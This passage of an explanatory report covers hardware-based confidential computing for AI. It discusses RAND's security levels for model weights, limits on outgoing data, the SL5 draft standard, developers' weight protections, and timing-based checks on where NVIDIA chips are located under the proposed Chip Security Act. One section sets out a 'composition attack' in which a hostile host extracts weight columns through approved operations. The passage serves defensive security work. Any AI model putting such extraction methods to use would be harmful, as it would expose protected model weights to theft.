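| Scrambling or noise | Weakly | No | No | Small models, less sensitive data |
| The hospital's own machine | Yes | No | Yes | Small models cheaply; large ones at high cost |
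| Staff limits and audits | Only if the provider is honest | Only if the host is honest | Partly | Any model |

A hospital that wants a large model but has no access to a TEE can check the provider's work today, but it can't hide its records from the provider unless it buys the machines. If a small model writes good enough summaries, running it in-house is faster and simpler than any of the cryptographic methods. A model owner has fewer options, because only multi-party computation can hide the weights from an untrusted host, and it is too slow for any model valuable enough to need that protection.

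## Which plans for protecting model weights assume the hardware exists?

Software alone cannot yet hide a large model's weights from a hostile host, so plans for protecting the most dangerous models depend on TEEs. The best-known plan, from the research institute RAND (2024), sets out five security levels based on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level specifies the attackers a system should withstand and the minimum measures this would probably require.

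| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Encrypted weights; a log of who opened them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | Weights kept only on servers; keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
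| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing "when available"; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if it should hold after all the others have failed. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach.

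### What SL4 and SL5 ask of a TEE

RAND's experts disagreed about much of SL4 and SL5, including how many people should have access to the weights. But they agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next step to take. RAND sets three conditions for using it:

- The TEE has to resist physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights has to be one that the TEE generated, and only the TEE may store it.
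- The TEE may run only signed code that the developer has specified in advance and had audited. That code can output the model's answers, but never the weights or the key.

The physical condition is the hardest to meet. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs offered no such physical protection, and chipmakers still exclude attacks like TEE.fail from their security guarantees. A B200 in confidential mode could meet the other two conditions and still fail this one.

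The condition on keys stops a thief from unlocking the weights with a stolen cloud account, but it doesn't protect the weights before the TEE encrypts them. If a developer trains a model on ordinary machines, someone may have copied the weights before then. For models that need SL4 or above, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner may want to isolate the weights from the start of training, so that even the owner cannot read them directly.

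The condition on code affects the developer's own researchers. They would break it by using a debugging tool that saves a copy of the model to disk or an unaudited program for studying the model's internals, however well the chip worked.

### What "when available" leaves open

RAND doesn't specify what a developer should do if its fastest machines have no TEE. Read loosely, "when available" lets the developer skip the measure and still claim SL4, so a company could avoid the requirement by buying chips without a TEE.

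A stricter reading fits RAND's framework better. RAND defines each level by the attackers a system can withstand, and says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. If the missing feature leaves a way in for a state-backed group, the system is not at SL4, even if the developer had no better chip to buy. RAND also warns that extra effort against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

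The other SL4 measures work with any chip. The most useful one here is probably the limit on outgoing data, which the developer enforces with hardware such as a deliberately slow cable. RAND suggests that no more than about 5% of the size of the weights should be able to leave a protected site in a year. For a model of 2 terabytes, that is:

0.05 × 2,000 GB = 100 GB a year, or about 3.2 kilobytes a second

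A thief would need 20 years to copy the whole model through that cable. But at roughly four bytes per token, the site could send out only about 800 tokens a second, which might be enough for a research team but would be far too few for a popular chatbot. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it would work without much harm to legitimate use, and others thought it ineffective and very costly. The measure is also weaker if a company has many sites, because a thief who controlled 20 of them could take a different 5% of the model from each and have all of it within a year.

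Large developers usually have more than one kind of chip. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Jang points out that Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, and that OpenAI has also ordered chips from Broadcom and AMD. Jang concludes that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre where they are used.

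A developer in this position can keep its most dangerous model on machines with a TEE, accept the lower speed or capacity, and run less sensitive models on the rest. If it has no such machines, it can keep the weights in a building it controls, with guards and a strict output limit, and disclose that it has not met the condition for data in use. Either option is safer than exempting the fastest cluster from the key server's requirements.

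### Beyond today's accelerators

In March 2026 the nonprofit SL5 Task Force published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of requirements for SL5, the highest security level. The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding to.

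The draft requires more from the accelerator than NVIDIA's current design provides. On a Blackwell system, the GPU's memory isolation and the checks on its code depend on the processor's TEE. The draft requires the accelerator to control its own memory and block the host from accessing it, whatever software the host runs. It also requires tamper protection around the accelerator's computing cores and memory, where the weights are readable.

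Thiergart and colleagues identify another gap, which they call a composition attack, in which the host uses only operations that the developer has approved but combines them in a harmful order. Multiplication is an approved operation because it makes up most of a model's computation. If a hostile host has the accelerator multiply a table of weights by the list (0, 1, 0, 0), the result is the table's second column. In normal use, that result would go on to the next layer. But if the host can follow the multiplication with an approved command to return a result, it gets that column of the weights, and it can get the other columns the same way.

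Checking signatures does not prevent this, because every piece of code is genuine. The accelerator's firmware could prevent it by accepting operations only in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, the developer can merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of them leaks anything. This needs no help from the chipmaker but makes the software harder to write.

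Besides relying on the chips, the draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves", each within a single building, on a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on bandwidth is supposed to stop theft even if all other defenses fail, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible.

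Timing is a problem for this plan. It is mainly meant for a company close to automating AI research, and Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Thiergart and colleagues warn that new security features take years to develop, so developers have to approach chipmakers while a chip is still being designed. A feature first requested in 2026 would probably not be ready by early 2027. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the work on RAND's five levels, wants the United States to speed things up with a national programme.

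RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the idea of five security levels to the methods behind a model, which are spread across code, documents and people's memories. Even a perfect TEE could not stop an employee from giving some of these methods away in a short conversation.

### What developers have put in place

Leading developers have publicly described far more plans for confidential computing than working systems. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists ten notable controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by a second employee, and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts, but the list does not include confidential computing. The company aims these controls at criminals, corporate spies and other non-state attackers, and says that defending against the most capable states and sophisticated insiders would take more than it has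 achieved so far.

The list may be incomplete, since Anthropic withheld some details for safety reasons. It may also be out of date, since the August edition changed the appendix on weight security, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is.

In a post on confidential inference, Anthropic wrote that the features for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, and that for now it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor. A trusted platform module could still prove that the server loading the model was running reviewed code with debugging off. This would catch altered software, but a provider that controlled the hypervisor might still read the weights from memory.

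According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company listed a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development as one of several candidate projects in February 2026. In April it instead chose a trial of extreme security practices, including isolated networks, and a way to check that an output came from a particular set of weights. By October it had a working prototype of the check and planned to move some inference onto isolated systems soon. The check can reveal that someone has swapped or altered a model, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying one.

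Anthropic is also preparing to use attestation more widely. A job advertisement from the company describes a system that would check every component of a machine before allowing work to run there. The engineer hired would also define what Anthropic requires of partners whose hardware does not yet provide attestation evidence. The advertisement does not show whether such a system is already in use.

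OpenAI's 2024 proposal, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, calls for GPUs that can prove they are genuine and for weights that stay encrypted until they reach the GPU. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* adds that only authorised GPUs should be able to decrypt the weights. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists the more conventional controls OpenAI said it already had: approval by several people, private network links, limits on outgoing traffic and some undisclosed detection methods.

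Google's TPUs had no confidential mode until the TPU 8tx, which the company announced in November 2026.

Confidential computing is further along where developers send their models to customers' buildings. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the arrangement between Dell and SpaceXAI, as well as Deepgram, which uses confidential computing to keep the weights of its voice models encrypted on customers' premises. RAND's condition on physical attacks matters most here, because the customer has physical access to the machine.

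### Using the same features to locate a chip

A chip that can sign statements about itself could also help show where it is. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved some there through front companies. In December 2025 Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built software that would use the confidential computing features of its GPUs to estimate which country a chip is in. NVIDIA had demonstrated the software privately but not released it (*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, Reuters story carried by The Standard).

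It works by timing messages. The customer installs a program that exchanges messages with NVIDIA's servers, as TechInformed explains, and the delay indicates how far away the chip could be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a company buys GPUs for a data centre in Singapore, and a server in the city gets a reply from one of them in 4 milliseconds. That GPU is within 400 km of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can make a GPU look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer, because the signal can't be made to travel faster.

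The reply also has to come from the right chip, or a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to reply in its place. The confidential computing features presumably provide this check. The server could send the chip a fresh random number to sign with its fused key, which NVIDIA says every Blackwell GPU has.

The method gives only a rough location. A 400 km circle around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, and an indirect network route can make an honest customer's chip look much farther away than it is. Near a border, timing alone may not show which country a chip is in.

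### Which chips already sold could take part?

NVIDIA planned to offer its chip tracking software for Blackwell first. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reports that the company was looking into supporting the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

| Generation | Root of trust for signed reports | Could it join through a software update? |
|---|---|---|
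| Blackwell | Yes | Yes, if the owner installs the program |
| Hopper | Yes | Probably; under study in December 2025 |
| Ampere, such as the A100 | No | Only with weaker evidence |

An Ampere chip could run a program that times messages, but it has no root of trust, so it could not prove that a reply came from it. No update can add a root of trust to the chip.

The software also depends on the owner's cooperation. NVIDIA describes it as an opt-in service that helps data centres monitor their GPUs, and Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reports that it only reads data and can't switch off a chip. A smuggler wouldn't install it, so the check can clear honest customers but can't find a missing chip unless the seller makes regular reports a condition of sale. Investigators would then have a reason to visit when a chip stopped reporting.

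The House version of the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make the Commerce Department require location verification before a company exports or re-exports an advanced chip, or transfers it within a foreign country, according to The Lobby News' summary, *Chip Security Act*. This would seem not to cover a chip that left the United States in 2024 and has stayed with its buyer, although a later resale might bring it under the rule.

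The bill's definition of location verification includes physical checks as well as software, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, so the bill doesn't depend entirely on chip features. An inspector can read the serial number of an A100 as easily as that of a B200, but inspections cost more and happen less often than software checks.

The Senate version of the bill would give companies 180 days to comply, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. They would have to report any chip diverted or tampered with, and stronger protections would follow in a later phase. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer with diverting NVIDIA chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, the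 Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) said the bill would probably be added to the Senate's annual defence bill, whose own prospects were still uncertain.

### Should such plans wait for better chips?

The case for waiting is that confidential computing was designed to protect a customer who wants the protection from a host who might be hostile. In a location check, the chip's owner may be the one cheating, and can work on the chip for months in a private workshop. Attacks that required much less than that have compromised Intel's signing keys. A government that relied on a weak check might approve more exports than it should, and might find the check hard to replace once companies had built their systems around it. On this view, the rules should wait until chips have tamper protection like that in the SL5 draft.

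Supporters of acting now reply that waiting also carries risks. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that without location checks the government must choose between restricting exports so broadly that buyers turn to Chinese chips and allowing exports that smugglers can divert. At 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, a two-year delay would also put over 1.7 million more GPUs into use without a compulsory check. Even a check that a skilled laboratory can defeat may stop a trader who wants to resell a few hundred servers quickly.

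One objection to covering only newer chips is that forbidden activity will move to older ones. If new GPUs report their location and A100s do not, smugglers will deal in A100s. The usual reply is that old chips become less useful as new ones improve. Suppose a country has secretly gathered 100,000 Blackwell GPUs that no check covers. By NVIDIA's figures, a Rubin GPU does five times as many low-precision operations per second, so the hidden stock would match 20,000 Rubins by that measure. At 1,000 racks a month, a year's production would add 864,000 Rubins, and the hidden chips would then make up about 2% of the combined computing power.

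How well this reply works depends on the rule's purpose. If the aim is to keep a rival from catching up, the hidden chips matter less each year as their share shrinks. But if an agreement bans something outright, such as training a model above a certain size, the hidden chips remain as capable of it as when they were made, and more efficient software may even bring the banned model within their reach. Checking compliance would then require attestation of what each chip is running as well as where it is, and inspectors would need another way to account for chips that cannot provide it.

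Missing hardware is less of a problem for protecting weights than for checking where chips are, because the model owner chooses which machines receive the key. If only a tenth of the world's chips had a suitable TEE, a developer could still refuse to run its most dangerous model on the rest. Location checks are harder because smugglers will choose chips that cannot report their location. The case for acting now is therefore strongest for weights, where a developer with enough protected machines gets the full benefit at once. It is reasonable to start location checks with the chips that have a root of trust, as long as nobody treats the absence of alarms as proof that smuggling has stopped.
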